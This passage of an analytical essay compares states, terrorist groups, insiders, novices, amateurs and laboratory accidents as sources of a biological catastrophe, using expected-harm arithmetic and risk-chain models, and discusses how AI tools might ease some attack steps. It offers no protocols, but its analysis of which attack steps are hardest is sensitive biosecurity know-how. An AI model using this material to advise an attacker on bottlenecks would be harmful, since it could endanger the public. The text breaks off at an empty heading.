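# Who could cause a biological catastrophe: amateurs, small groups or states

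## The actors, and what counts as a catastrophe

People can start an epidemic deliberately, by releasing a disease agent as a weapon, or accidentally, through a laboratory leak. Research on catastrophic biological risk studies how likely such a release is to cause an outbreak with mass deaths across many countries, and who would probably be responsible. The historical record is only a partial guide. Governments ran biological weapons programmes through most of the twentieth century, and in recent decades criminals and terrorists have each accounted for about one recorded incident a year, many of them hoaxes or threats. But a global catastrophe of this kind has no precedent, so *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) bases its estimates of the odds on an expert survey, an earlier risk assessment and simple models.

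Some people think skilled and determined attackers pose most of the danger, while others think accidents and failed attempts by unskilled people together pose more. They disagree partly about the evidence, but a fair amount of the dispute comes from using "novice", "accident" and "catastrophe" in different senses.

### Who the actors are

A state programme, meaning a government's organised effort to develop biological weapons, has public money, trained staff and time. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list eleven countries that ran offensive programmes at some point between 1915 and 2000, several for decades. The motives are mostly military. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) lists deterrence, covert attack and suspicion of what a rival is building, and adds that a large bureaucracy can advance a programme even where political leaders never made it a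 goal.

Terrorist organisations and cults have no government backing. They can pool skills and equipment (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026), but they usually have far fewer trained people and far less money than a state. Their aims range from political to apocalyptic. The word "group" can cover very different sizes and levels of capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the risks of AI models, describes a "moderately capable" group as having hundreds of researchers with doctoral-level skills and the facilities of a research institute or biotechnology company, which few people would picture when they hear "terrorist cell".

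An insider is a trained person who misuses legitimate access to a laboratory. Insiders need no accomplices, and they need little money because their employer has already paid for the equipment. Chan and colleagues treat them as a distinct risk because they can get past the identity checks, authorisation and monitoring that stop an outsider. Their motive may be a grievance or strong belief of which their colleagues are unaware.

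Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* models the malicious novice on the average American mass shooter, a man in his mid-thirties who acts alone and has no particular expertise or resources. Novices far outnumber people with laboratory training.

Amateur biologists mean well and work outside universities, companies and government laboratories, mostly on small budgets. Their skill varies a great deal. Community laboratories bring novices together with trained professionals and run hands-on workshops, according to *DIY biology a risk in the making*, an essay on the movement. The Canadian magazine Maclean's, in *Rise of the biohackers*, noted that amateurs can work without the formal ethics reviews and safety inspections that institutions face. But the community has written a code of ethics for its own members, according to *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science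 Research*, a Swiss study.

Professional laboratories have the most skilled people, steady funding and, in some cases, daily contact with dangerous agents. Their purpose is research, diagnosis or treatment, so, insiders aside, the danger they pose is accidents. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, argued that policymakers have underrated this danger while high-risk laboratories and dangerous incidents have both increased.

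These labels hide a lot of variation. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing an actor by six attributes instead: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang also compares how twelve AI developers describe the people who might misuse their models, and finds that their descriptions of the least skilled actors differ considerably. Amazon worries about "a non-subject matter expert", which could include a physics professor. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The Emirati company G42 refers to a person with only introductory biology experience. A finding that novices failed or succeeded at a task means little unless we know which of these people took part. In its plainest sense, "novice" means a person with little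 or no laboratory experience, whatever their intentions.

### Meaning harm and being able to do it

Yassif and colleagues distinguish between the intention to cause a catastrophe and the capability to do so. A deliberate catastrophe requires an actor with both, and most actors have at most one. Professional scientists have a good deal of capability, but nearly all of them have no wish to hurt anyone. Many states also have the capability, but a global epidemic would not advance their political, economic or military aims. Many other actors do wish to cause harm. Yassif and colleagues quote the biosecurity official Lawrence Kerr as saying that the world at one time had 3,000 named apocalyptic groups, though this figure does not show how many of them could have run a laboratory. Millett and Snyder-Beattie judged in 2017 that non-state actors had so far lacked the capabilities for a catastrophic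 attack, but expected that this might change as biotechnology became more accessible.

Few actors are therefore both willing and able to cause a biological catastrophe: some insiders, perhaps a group that manages to recruit scientists, and perhaps a government in desperate circumstances. Their scarcity only limits the risk of a successful deliberate catastrophe. Able people with no ill intent can still have accidents, and hostile people with little ability can botch an attempt, infect themselves or cause an unplanned release.

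*AI and Biorisk*, an explainer by Batalis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts users into two classes by scientific skill. "Scientifically naive" users have no scientific knowledge or only the basics, and little or no hands-on experience. "Scientifically knowledgeable" users understand the concepts and the research techniques. In her assessment, both can cause biological harm without AI. A naive user is more likely to pursue an existing agent, because information about it is available, whereas changing an agent or devising a new one takes deeper understanding. A knowledgeable user can do either by drawing on the scientific literature and past experience.

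AI helps beginners and experts in different ways. A chatbot can find, choose and translate technical material for a beginner, while for an expert it mainly speeds up routine tasks. Specialised biological design tools, which predict or generate molecules, favoured experts because using them took knowledge of both programming and biology. Batalis also raises the possibility that some people who would never have tried to make biological weapons might try if they believe chatbots have made it easy, whether or not this is true.

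Two cautions apply to this scheme. Her statement that novices can cause harm covers biological harm of any size, so it does not imply that they can cause a catastrophe, and she adds that success depends on practical laboratory work as well as information. She was also writing about the tools of autumn 2023. By September 2026, Chan and colleagues had reported AI agents that beat the median human expert on several computer-based laboratory-design tasks, although they found that physical execution and tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is hard to write down) were still substantial barriers.

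### Biosafety, biosecurity and the gap between them

Specialists divide prevention into biosafety and biosecurity. In WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024), biosafety covers the practices that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. Biosecurity covers the protection and control of biological material, technology and information to prevent their loss, theft, misuse or release. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists, distinguishes more simply between accidental release and intentional harm, and adds a third category for published information that makes it easier for others to cause harm, accidentally or on purpose.

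Some cases are hard to classify as either accidental or deliberate. WHO counts accidental loss as a biosecurity matter too, and its definition of an accident includes negligence. Botched attempts to make a weapon are even harder to classify. Chan and colleagues define biosafety as concerning accidental harm that arises from legitimate research. Someone who infects himself while making a weapon has had an accident, but his research was not legitimate, and the harm is not the one he intended. A leak from a secret state weapons programme raises the same difficulty. Two analysts who agree about every event could therefore disagree about how much of the risk comes from accidents, because one counts such cases as accidents and the other counts them as malicious projects.

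### Local harm and spreading harm

Some biological agents harm only the people exposed to the released material. The harm is then limited by how much the attacker can produce and how many people it reaches. Causing very large harm with such an agent requires production and delivery on a very large scale, which governments are better placed to achieve.

If an agent passes from person to person, the final toll depends much more on how the disease spreads than on how much of it anyone released. Suppose each infected person infects two others on average. One case becomes two, then four, then eight, and the twentieth round of infection alone produces about a million new cases (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Real epidemics slow down as people gain immunity, keep apart or receive treatment, and an outbreak dies out if each person infects fewer than one other on average. In the records that Millett and Snyder-Beattie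 used, Japan's attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War caused 330 casualties each on average, but one led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

The damage from a disease that spreads therefore depends less on the actor's resources. A single infected laboratory worker could in principle start the same epidemic as a planned attack, which is why the comparison includes accidents. Spread also affects who would want such a weapon. A government with a limited military aim has good reason to avoid a disease that may come back to its own population, but this would not deter a group that hopes for the end of the world. Yassif and colleagues warn, however, that a state that intends a contained attack may cause a much wider outbreak, and that a weapons programme may leak.

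Analysts often limit their work along these lines. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers only epidemics that individuals or very small groups start deliberately. It leaves state misuse and attacks with non-contagious agents for separate analysis, so its conclusions do not apply to bioterrorism as a whole.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

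There is no agreed death toll at which a biological event counts as a catastrophe. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a scale of six overlapping steps: incidents, events, disasters, crises, global catastrophic risk and existential risk. They loosely set global catastrophe at 100 million deaths and existential risk at human extinction. *No Place to Hide?*, a paper on how regions might withstand global disasters, refers to tens to hundreds of millions of deaths or more. At the low end, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

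Other definitions set no numerical threshold. *For the Good of the Globe*, an article on the moral duties of states, adopts Schoch-Spana and colleagues' definition of a global catastrophic biological risk as a sudden and widespread disaster that governments and the private sector together cannot control. Yassif and colleagues require severe damage to human civilisation. Under the first definition, the same pathogen could cause a catastrophe in one decade but only a manageable epidemic in another, when the world was better prepared. *Climate Endgame* does use numerical thresholds, set at 10% and 25% of the world's population for disasters of any origin, but calls them "partly arbitrary".

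COVID-19 shows how much these standards differ. It was associated with about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, 150 times the forecasting study's threshold, but Yassif and colleagues place it below the level of a global catastrophic event.

Which actors could cause a catastrophe depends on how many deaths count as one. At a threshold of 1,000 deaths, an attack with an agent that does not spread can qualify, and a state or a capable group is the natural candidate. At 100 million, it is hard to see how anything but a spreading disease could kill enough people. States then matter less as deliberate attackers and more as places from which a pathogen might escape, while apocalyptic groups and laboratory accidents become more important. The threshold also affects which forecasters expect more attacks. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a 2022 tournament that compared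 specialists with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The biorisk specialists expected more biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000.

### Expected harm

To compare frequent small events with rare large ones, analysts multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do. The median expert in the forecasting study put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, which gives:

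0.003 per year × 100,000 deaths = 300 expected deaths per year

The figure of 300 deaths a year is a long-run average. In nearly every year the number would be zero, and once in a few centuries it would be enormous. The calculation also understates the danger if some of those epidemics would kill millions.

How much the largest events matter depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a figure from earlier studies of chemical and biological terrorism, in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Each tenfold increase in deaths therefore roughly triples the expected harm. If this pattern holds, most expected deaths come from a few extreme events, and a tally of past incidents, nearly all of them small, is a poor guide to which actor carries the most risk. It is uncertain whether the pattern does hold.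 Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the extrapolation "naive", and it extends a record of mostly tiny attacks to events that would kill billions. It also takes no account of who the attackers are, although a lone novice and a state laboratory can hardly have the same chance of scaling up an attack tenfold.

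## The argument that accidents and botched attempts outweigh deliberate attacks

Few people are both willing and able to start a catastrophic epidemic. Many more might start one by mistake, at least in a future where the tools are cheap and easy to use. Some writers on catastrophic risk therefore suspect that carelessness and incompetence add up to the larger danger, even though any one careless person is very unlikely to cause a disaster. The argument has four premises:

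1. Inexperienced people who work with biological agents, or soon could, far outnumber capable attackers.
2. An accident needs no intent, so threats of punishment or retaliation cannot deter it.
3. Unskilled people contain their work badly.
4. A release does not have to go to plan to do harm.

The claim about numbers is partly a matter of logic. *Error and Terror*, an essay by the existential-risk writer Torres that takes its two terms from the astronomer Martin Rees, points out that anyone who might misuse a dangerous technology on purpose might also misuse it by mistake. The people who could err therefore include every would-be attacker as well as everyone with good intentions. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) imagines "perhaps hundreds of millions" of hobbyists around the world handling dangerous microbes. The actual movement was much smaller. In 2012 the website DIYbio.org had just over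 2,000 members, and only a fraction of them regularly did experiments.

Accidents are hard to deter because good character does not prevent them. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, sees no apparent connection between being moral and avoiding errors, so even a population of entirely peaceful people would have accidents. Although regulators cannot deter a slip of the hand, they can use inspections, licences and liability to deter the negligence that makes slips likely. These measures reach institutions much more easily than someone working at home, so accidents are harder to deter among amateurs than in professional laboratories.

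Worry about poor containment goes back at least to Schmidt's *Diffusion of synthetic biology* (2008). Synthetic biology, which tries to make organisms easier to engineer, was attracting chemists, physicists and computer scientists who were not routinely taught biosafety. Universities could respond with training and safety committees. Schmidt thought such measures "practically useless" for biohackers, who answer to no public authority, though he conceded there might be rather few of them.

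The last premise applies mainly to diseases that spread from person to person, because the toll then depends little on how the release happened.

To show how small chances accumulate, Torres imagines that 500 people in a world of ten billion have access to a "doomsday button", and that each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that none of them presses it in a decade is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the world almost certainly ends within ten years. In another version, from *Error and Terror*, everyone on Earth has a button and each person's chance of error is one in 100 million, which still gives an average of 100 accidental presses.

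The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every error is catastrophic, and very few biological accidents are anywhere near that severe. If only one accidental press in a thousand caused the catastrophe, the risk from the same 500 people would fall from over 99% per decade to about 0.5%. The conclusion is also a forecast, not a finding about present risks. Torres writes that error "could pose an even greater threat than terror" if future technologies become widely accessible.

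### Three versions and who defends them

The argument has three versions, which differ in who makes the mistake: a well-meaning amateur, a malicious novice, or a trained professional in a laboratory or a state weapons programme. Evidence for one version is often weak evidence for the others.

Accidents by well-meaning amateurs have attracted the most comment. The New Atlantis' *The Promise and Perils of Synthetic Biology* (2006) described the "biohacker" as someone who might engineer organisms out of curiosity or to show off, not necessarily meaning harm. The worry became more prominent in 2012, when two leading journals planned to publish research on a mutated bird flu virus. According to China Daily's *Fears that amateurs might make deadly virus* (2012), some scientists feared that curious amateurs would recreate the virus and release it by accident. "I worry about the garage scientist,"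 said Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota. In an NBC News story reposted by Synthbiopedia (2013), the geneticist Craig Venter used "bio-error" for the consequences of untrained people altering DNA. He also thought that too much regulation could do as much harm as too little.

Neither remark ranks accidents above terrorism. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Technologies* (2015) doesn't either. It describes analysts' main concern as a synthetic organism that causes harm "whether by error or terror". Torres comes closest to defending the full claim, but only for a world in which dangerous tools are common.

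Several people who knew the amateur biology movement thought fear of it was misplaced. Kuiken wrote in *DIYbio* that much of the alarm was overblown because critics overestimated what amateurs could do, and that the community policed itself well. Scientific American's *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?* described making a deadly virus as far beyond the typical citizen scientist. A report from the Center for Global Security Research, quoted in KQED's *If You’re Scared About DIY Bio Labs, Read This Story* (2016), called the lone biohacker secretly working on dangerous pathogens a "greatly exaggerated threat", because the scenario generally depends on amateurs at home being able to do what professionals cannot yet do.

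The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The sceptics described what amateurs could do a decade or more ago, while Torres described a future in which the work has become easy. The sceptics' case is also stronger against the idea that an amateur will create something new than against the possibility that one will mishandle something that already exists.

No published work clearly argues that malicious novices' failed plots are more dangerous than successful ones. In *Agential Risks*, Torres describes a hypothetical doomsday cult that accidentally releases a pathogen while preparing for its chosen day, and *Error and Terror* describes a terrorist whose creation escapes and proves deadlier than he intended. Torres gives no probability for either scenario and does not say that failed plots are the greater danger. The closest to a defence of that view is a 2020 paper by Sandberg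 and Nelson. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, summarises it as claiming that numerous weak actors, malicious or incompetent, pose most of the danger as a class. That claim does not distinguish plots that succeed against the odds from plots that fail in a harmful way.

The argument's premises apply differently to botched attempts than to hobbyists' accidents. Malicious novices are much rarer than hobbyists, and because they have intent, the police can look for them and the law can deter some of them. But they want a dangerous agent, which a hobbyist has no reason to want. Someone hiding from the police is also hiding from safety inspectors, and may be slow to seek help after an infection. Any release a malicious novice causes is therefore more likely to do serious harm.

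Experienced professionals also have accidents. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, warned about civilian research after 22 virologists announced that they wanted to expand work on making a deadly bird flu transmissible between mammals. At the time, there were no international regulations or guidelines for deciding on such projects.

For state weapons programmes, the Reflective Disequilibrium blog post *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release of pandemic bioweapons?* (2020) argues explicitly that accidents are a greater risk than deliberate attacks. It reasons that a government would release a pandemic weapon on purpose only as an act of national suicide. As a probable upper limit on how often that would happen, it takes the rate at which nuclear weapons are used, which it puts at less than once in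 several centuries for each nuclear power. The Soviet biological programme, by contrast, had several accidental releases into the surrounding community within about a decade. On those figures, an accident is at least ten times as likely as deliberate use.

This comparison is between two things the same state might do, so it does not show whether states or terrorists are the greater danger, or which of the two events would be worse. A government desperate enough to use a pandemic weapon might well be fighting a nuclear war at the same time, when other countries would be least able to contain an epidemic. Deliberate use could then be rarer and still account for a large share of the expected harm.

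### A break-even example

All three versions compare the same kind of product:

expected harm = number of actors × chance that each causes a release × chance that the release spreads × harm if it spreads

Suppose that over some period there are 1,000 careless actors, each with a 1% chance of causing a release, and that 1% of those releases spread widely. Suppose there are also two capable attackers, each with a 10% chance of managing a release, and that half of those releases spread. These numbers are invented to make the two sides equal:

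Accidents: 1,000 × 1% × 1% = 0.1 expected epidemics

Attacks: 2 × 10% × 50% = 0.1 expected epidemics

If every epidemic killed a million people, careless actors and attackers, as groups, would each account for 100,000 expected deaths. The careless actors outnumber the attackers by 500 to one, but their lower chances of release and spread fully offset that difference.

Halving one factor can determine which group poses the greater risk. If better training cuts the careless actors' chance of a release to 0.5%, the expected number of epidemics from accidents falls to 0.05, and attackers account for two thirds of the total risk. If the police stop one of the two attackers, the expected number from attacks falls to 0.05, and accidents account for two thirds. An analyst who started with slightly different guesses would therefore have reached the opposite ranking with equal confidence.

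Nobody knows the number of actors, the chance of release or the chance of spread to within a factor of two. Reflective Disequilibrium cites estimates of the chance that a laboratory worker infected with a transmissible flu virus sets off widespread transmission. A simulation gave 10% to 20%, and simpler models ranged from 5% to 60%. That is a twelvefold range for one factor, in a case that researchers have studied. If each of the three estimates could be ten times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

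The example's most generous assumption is probably that an attack and an accident would do equal harm. Someone who wants mass deaths will try to choose an agent and a place of release that would cause them, while an accident involves whatever agent someone was working on, wherever they were working. If the average attack that spread would kill ten times as many people as the average accident that spread, the attackers in the example would account for ten times the expected harm, and the careless group would have to be ten times larger to match that.

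Averages can also mislead. Most of the 1,000 people may work with organisms that could never start an epidemic, so their accidents would add nothing to the risk. Perhaps ten of them account for all of it. The relevant number is then how many people handle something capable of spreading, which is much harder to count than a website's members. GovAI has tried to estimate the risk from deliberate lone attackers by combining past cases, expert judgements and comparisons with similar events. No comparable estimate seems to exist for amateurs' accidents.

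### Most failures release nothing, and most releases do not spread

Incompetent people are less likely to produce a dangerous organism, though more likely to let one escape if they do. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, describe amateur groups in London and Manchester that struggled with basic laboratory techniques. An experiment that fails at that stage wastes some material but produces no dangerous organism.

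The premises about numbers and poor containment are therefore in tension, because the least skilled people are the most numerous and careless but also the least likely to have anything that could start an epidemic. The danger lies with people who are skilled enough to obtain or grow a harmful agent but not to contain it. Their number is unknown. It could grow if new tools make biological work easier without making it safer, which is essentially what Schmidt feared from the attempt to take the skill out of biotechnology.

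A released microbe may also fail to cause an epidemic. Genetically engineered microbes generally seem less fit than their natural relatives and would probably die off quickly outside the laboratory, according to The New Atlantis. Even a contagious infection can end after the first few cases, by luck or because health officials trace and isolate people in time.

The history of weapons programmes seems to support this, since their staff had many accidental infections but few, if any, caused pandemics. Reflective Disequilibrium attributes this to the agents involved. Almost all had little capacity to spread between people, and the few exceptions had either a vaccine or a low death rate. But the Soviet programme did try to produce deadly pandemic pathogens, and failed with the biotechnology of the 1980s. A future programme with the same ambitions and similar accidents might produce them with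 better technology. The low chance that an accidental infection would start a pandemic therefore reflects which agents the laboratories held, and it could rise without anyone becoming more careless.

Wider access to biotechnology does not clearly shift the comparison towards accidents. In an interview quoted in *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher Toby Ord warns that it also enlarges, by thousands or millions of times, the pool of people that might include someone who wants to kill everyone. In the break-even example, multiplying both the 1,000 careless actors and the two attackers by ten keeps the sides level, at one expected epidemic each. Wider access would tip the balance towards accidents only if it added careless people faster than dangerous ones, or raised the careless people's chance of a harmful release by more than the dangerous people's. Either is possible, but growth in the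 number of people doing biology does not establish it.

### Could a well-meaning person cause the very worst outcome?

The comparison so far has treated all epidemics as roughly the same size. But accidents by well-meaning people arguably account for very little of the risk of an epidemic that would kill a substantial fraction of humanity. Natural pathogens rarely combine all the traits that an attacker seeking mass death would want, and making one far more dangerous than those found in nature would probably take a long, deliberate effort. Scientists who alter viruses for legitimate reasons are usually trying to learn how viruses might evolve naturally. If one of their viruses escaped, it might cause something like a bad natural pandemic, but it would be unlikely to be far worse. Montague reaches a stronger conclusion differently, using a model in which well-meaning or accidental actors cannot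 produce a novel agent of very high consequence.

This reasoning is persuasive about what people are likely to create by mistake, but much less so about what they might release. Natural pathogens don't have to be designed, so someone who mishandles a stored sample or becomes infected while studying one could release it without having done the hardest part of an attacker's work. Klotz and Sylvester define potential pandemic pathogens as potentially very contagious, potentially very deadly and not currently present in the human population, and their examples include viruses that arose in nature. According to Reflective Disequilibrium, SARS, the respiratory disease that caused an international outbreak in 2003, has since escaped from virology laboratories six times. None of those escapes started another international epidemic.

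There seems to be a limit to how much harm natural pathogens can do. As Reflective Disequilibrium notes, humanity could hardly have survived alongside many diseases that were both highly contagious and usually fatal. An escaped natural virus could plausibly kill 100,000 people, or many millions, and still fall well short of threatening civilisation. Such accidents therefore matter a good deal if the threshold for a catastrophe is 100,000 deaths, but much less if it is the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. The same goes for accidents in a weapons programme, except that its staff may have designed the escaped agent to exceed the natural limit.

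The main known exception among well-meaning projects is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that make up ordinary life. Some scientists hoped eventually to create them for legitimate purposes, but the bacteria could cause a catastrophe even if nobody intended harm. In a statement published with the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, Venter called for a halt to efforts to create mirror life until scientists understand the risks better, while acknowledging possible benefits for drug development. His proposal addresses accidents unusually early, before there is anything to contain. It also depends on the researchers being well-meaning, because such people have a reason to stop when colleagues show them that their project might cause a catastrophe.

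## Mathematical models of which actors succeed

The break-even example gave each group a single probability of causing a release. In practice, a deliberate attack takes several steps, and an actor must pass all of them to succeed. A risk chain multiplies the probabilities of passing each step, which can help determine whether many weak actors or a few strong ones would produce more successful attacks.

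### The Sandberg and Nelson model

Several later studies build on the risk chain from Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). Their model gives every actor a level of power, roughly its resources and ability.

Power follows a power law, the same kind of distribution that Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied to deaths per attack. The number of actors falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in power. If that factor were ten, a world with 10,000 actors at the lowest level would have 1,000 with ten times their power and 100 with a hundred times their power.

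The chance of passing a step rises with power along a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. Very weak actors nearly always fail and very strong ones nearly always succeed, so extra resources matter most to those in between. If a chain has N independent steps of equal difficulty, then:

expected successes at power x = n(x) × s(x)ᴺ

Here n(x) is the number of actors with power x, and s(x) is the chance that each of them passes one step. A simple choice is n(x) = C / xᵃ and s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))). Increasing a makes powerful actors rarer. An actor with power m has a 50% chance of passing, and k sets how steeply the chance rises around m.

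More powerful actors are fewer, but each is more likely to complete all the steps needed to cause a catastrophe. The perpetrator is most likely to come from the level of power at which the number of actors multiplied by their chance of success is greatest. Sandberg and Nelson found that if a catastrophe occurs, a powerful actor is probably responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. If fewer steps are needed, however, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

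If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one has the most effect on the chance of success. Suppose an actor has a 90% chance at each of three steps and a 0.1% chance at a fourth. The chance of passing all four is 0.9³ × 0.001, or about 0.07%. Making one of the easy steps certain would raise that only to 0.08%, while raising the chance at the hard step to 1% would raise it to 0.7%. A tool that helps only with the easy steps could therefore make little difference to who completes a project, even if those steps are most of the work.

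### Why fewer steps favour weak actors

In an invented world, 10,000 weak actors each have a 0.1 chance of passing any step, and ten strong actors each have a 0.9 chance.

| Steps | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 | 93% |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 | 58% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 2% |

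Each extra step eliminates nine in ten of the remaining weak actors but only one in ten of the strong ones. Weak actors start out a thousand times as numerous as strong ones, and each step divides that ratio by nine. They still slightly outnumber the strong actors after three steps, but not after four.

Removing a step, by contrast, helps weak actors more than strong ones. Going from four steps to three adds nine expected successes among weak actors and only 0.7 among strong ones, because weak actors were very likely to fail the removed step and strong actors would probably have passed it.

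A tool that makes a step easier has a smaller effect than one that removes it. If a tool raised the weak actors' chance at one of four steps from 0.1 to 0.5, their expected successes would rise from one to five, still fewer than the strong actors' 6.6. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) cites Sandberg and Nelson for the claim that easing several steps effectively shortens the chain. It estimates that ESM3, an AI model used in protein design, could ease four of seven steps, but describes the estimate as subjective. The effect also depends on how much easier those steps become and whether the hardest step is among them.

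The model counts successful attacks, not deaths. At three steps, weak actors have ten successes and strong actors have 7.3, but strong actors would cause more deaths if their attacks were twice as deadly.

It also leaves out most accidents that could happen along the way. Sandberg and Nelson's abstract is about deliberate attack, although *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quotes their chain as starting from an "irresponsible, misguided, or malicious" intention. Either way, the chain ends with an actor releasing an agent as planned, and an accident can happen before then. In the invented world, 100 weak actors and about eight strong ones get past the second step. If by then they had something that could escape and spread, weak actors would make up over 90% of those who could have an accident, although strong actors would complete most of the four-step attacks.

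A botched attempt is therefore equivalent to a shorter chain of steps, which favours less capable actors. How much this adds to the risk depends on whether people who get halfway have anything dangerous, and that cannot be determined from a model with abstract steps.

### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the chances in this way assumes that passing one step is unrelated to an actor's chance of passing the next. That is unlikely, because someone who has passed a difficult step is probably more skilled than the rest of the group.

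Differences in skill within a group can greatly increase the number of its members expected to succeed. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 actors classed as weak are talented and have a 0.9 chance of completing each of four steps, while the other 9,900 have a chance of about 0.092. The group's average chance at the first step is 0.1. An analyst who applied that average to every actor and every step would expect one actor to complete all four, but the expected number is about 66, nearly all of them from the talented 1%.

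Sandberg and Nelson's full model partly avoids this problem because power varies continuously, so those 100 people would count as stronger actors. The risk of this error is greatest when an analyst groups people under a label such as "novice". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) deals with it by estimating, separately for each tier of actor, the probability of passing each step given that the actor has passed all the earlier ones. The product of these probabilities is then exact, but the data are harder to get, since a test of a later step would have to use people who had succeeded at the earlier ones.

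Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, warns that a chain of steps may oversimplify real plans, some of which skip steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* allows for alternative routes past the same step. An actor fails at that step only if every route fails, so two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a combined chance of 1 − 0.9², or 19%. A model that includes only one route would put the chance at 10%, about half the combined figure.

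Walsh also points out that the probability of an attack and the harm it does are connected. An agent that causes more severe disease may be harder to acquire and may provoke a stronger public health response. Changing one number while holding the others fixed can therefore be misleading.

Walsh's calculation shows how small differences at each step in a chain can multiply into a large difference in risk. He used scores from an OpenAI trial as stand-ins for the chances of success at five steps, and assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. This gave 500 expected deaths for people with internet access alone and 1,700 for people who also had a chatbot. If all five steps were equally likely to succeed, raising the chance at each from about 35% to 44% would produce that increase. But experts' marks for written answers are not probabilities of success in a laboratory, and Walsh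 presents the exercise as theoretical.

### Montague's argument that only well-funded attackers matter

Montague argues that one step is so much harder than the rest that it excludes both accidental and poorly funded developers.

He argues that an agent capable of causing a global catastrophe must be able to spread over large areas and must be new, because defenders respond slowly to a disease they do not understand. But the maker of a new agent doesn't know how it will spread either. The spread of a disease depends mostly on the people it infects and how they live, and very little of that can be worked out from the agent's design. A developer would have to test it in realistic conditions, change it and test it again. Each round has to wait for the results of the last, and any change could invalidate earlier results.

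Montague concludes that the developer must be well funded, to pay for all this testing, and must intend harm. Someone might complete one cycle of designing, building and testing by accident, but nobody redesigns a product many times without meaning to. Releasing a prototype to test it would not solve the problem, because the authorities could also see any obvious effects, and measuring subtle ones would take a large effort.

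Governments have the money, but Montague thinks they broadly avoid biological weapons because there are easier ways to make war. That leaves ideological organisations large enough to pay for testing and small enough to escape notice. He allows a possible exception for agents that attack farming, where conditions are more uniform and testing would be easier. He does not expect AI to remove the bottleneck, which is a lack of data about the outside world.

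Montague's conclusion about well-funded attackers is closer to Sandberg and Nelson's main result than he suggests. He presents it as a correction to their 2020 paper, which he summarizes as finding that weak actors pose most of the danger as a class. That summary fits only their finding about short chains and omits the result they state first in their abstract, that the likely perpetrator is powerful. Their paper therefore gives only conditional support to the view that numerous weak actors are the main danger.

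Montague's reasoning has a gap where he moves from deliberate to malicious work. Repeated redesign requires intention, so anyone is unlikely to develop such an agent without noticing, but the intention could be scientific. The virologists who wanted to expand research on making a deadly bird flu transmissible between mammals meant no harm, yet they were proposing deliberate, well-funded work on the property that Montague considers hardest to engineer.

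Montague also says little about accidental release. In a note, he classes the escape of a naturally occurring pathogen as a laboratory safety threat, which puts it outside his model. That is a reasonable limit for a paper on engineered threats, but it means that his dismissal of "accidental actors" does not cover ordinary laboratory leaks. It also does not cover a leak from a weapons programme, whose staff could meet both of his conditions and still make a mistake. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that unauthorised or accidental release accounts for more than 80% of the risk from state programmes. If that is even roughly right, the developers Montague worries about most would also be a source of accidents.

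Known pathogens are another large exclusion. Montague accepts that they can be dangerous but thinks existing knowledge makes them much less so. In his test case, smallpox, doctors already have vaccines and know how the disease spreads, and governments would recognise a global crisis as soon as someone diagnosed the first patients correctly, so he judges that they could probably contain it. Containment would depend on governments acting quickly and having enough vaccine in the right places. COVID-19 kept killing people long after scientists knew how it spread and how to vaccinate against it. Known pathogens therefore still matter at the lower thresholds for a catastrophe.

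Even for new agents, the conclusion depends on how much harder it is to test for spread than to complete the earlier steps, which nobody has measured. Montague describes it as "tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder", and says he built a theoretical model because empirical data are lacking. Suppose 10,000 weak actors reached this step and relied on luck instead of testing. If each had a one in 10,000 chance, one of them would be expected to succeed, which is a serious risk. If each had a one in ten million chance, the expected number would be 0.001, which is negligible.

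### GovAI's model of lone attackers

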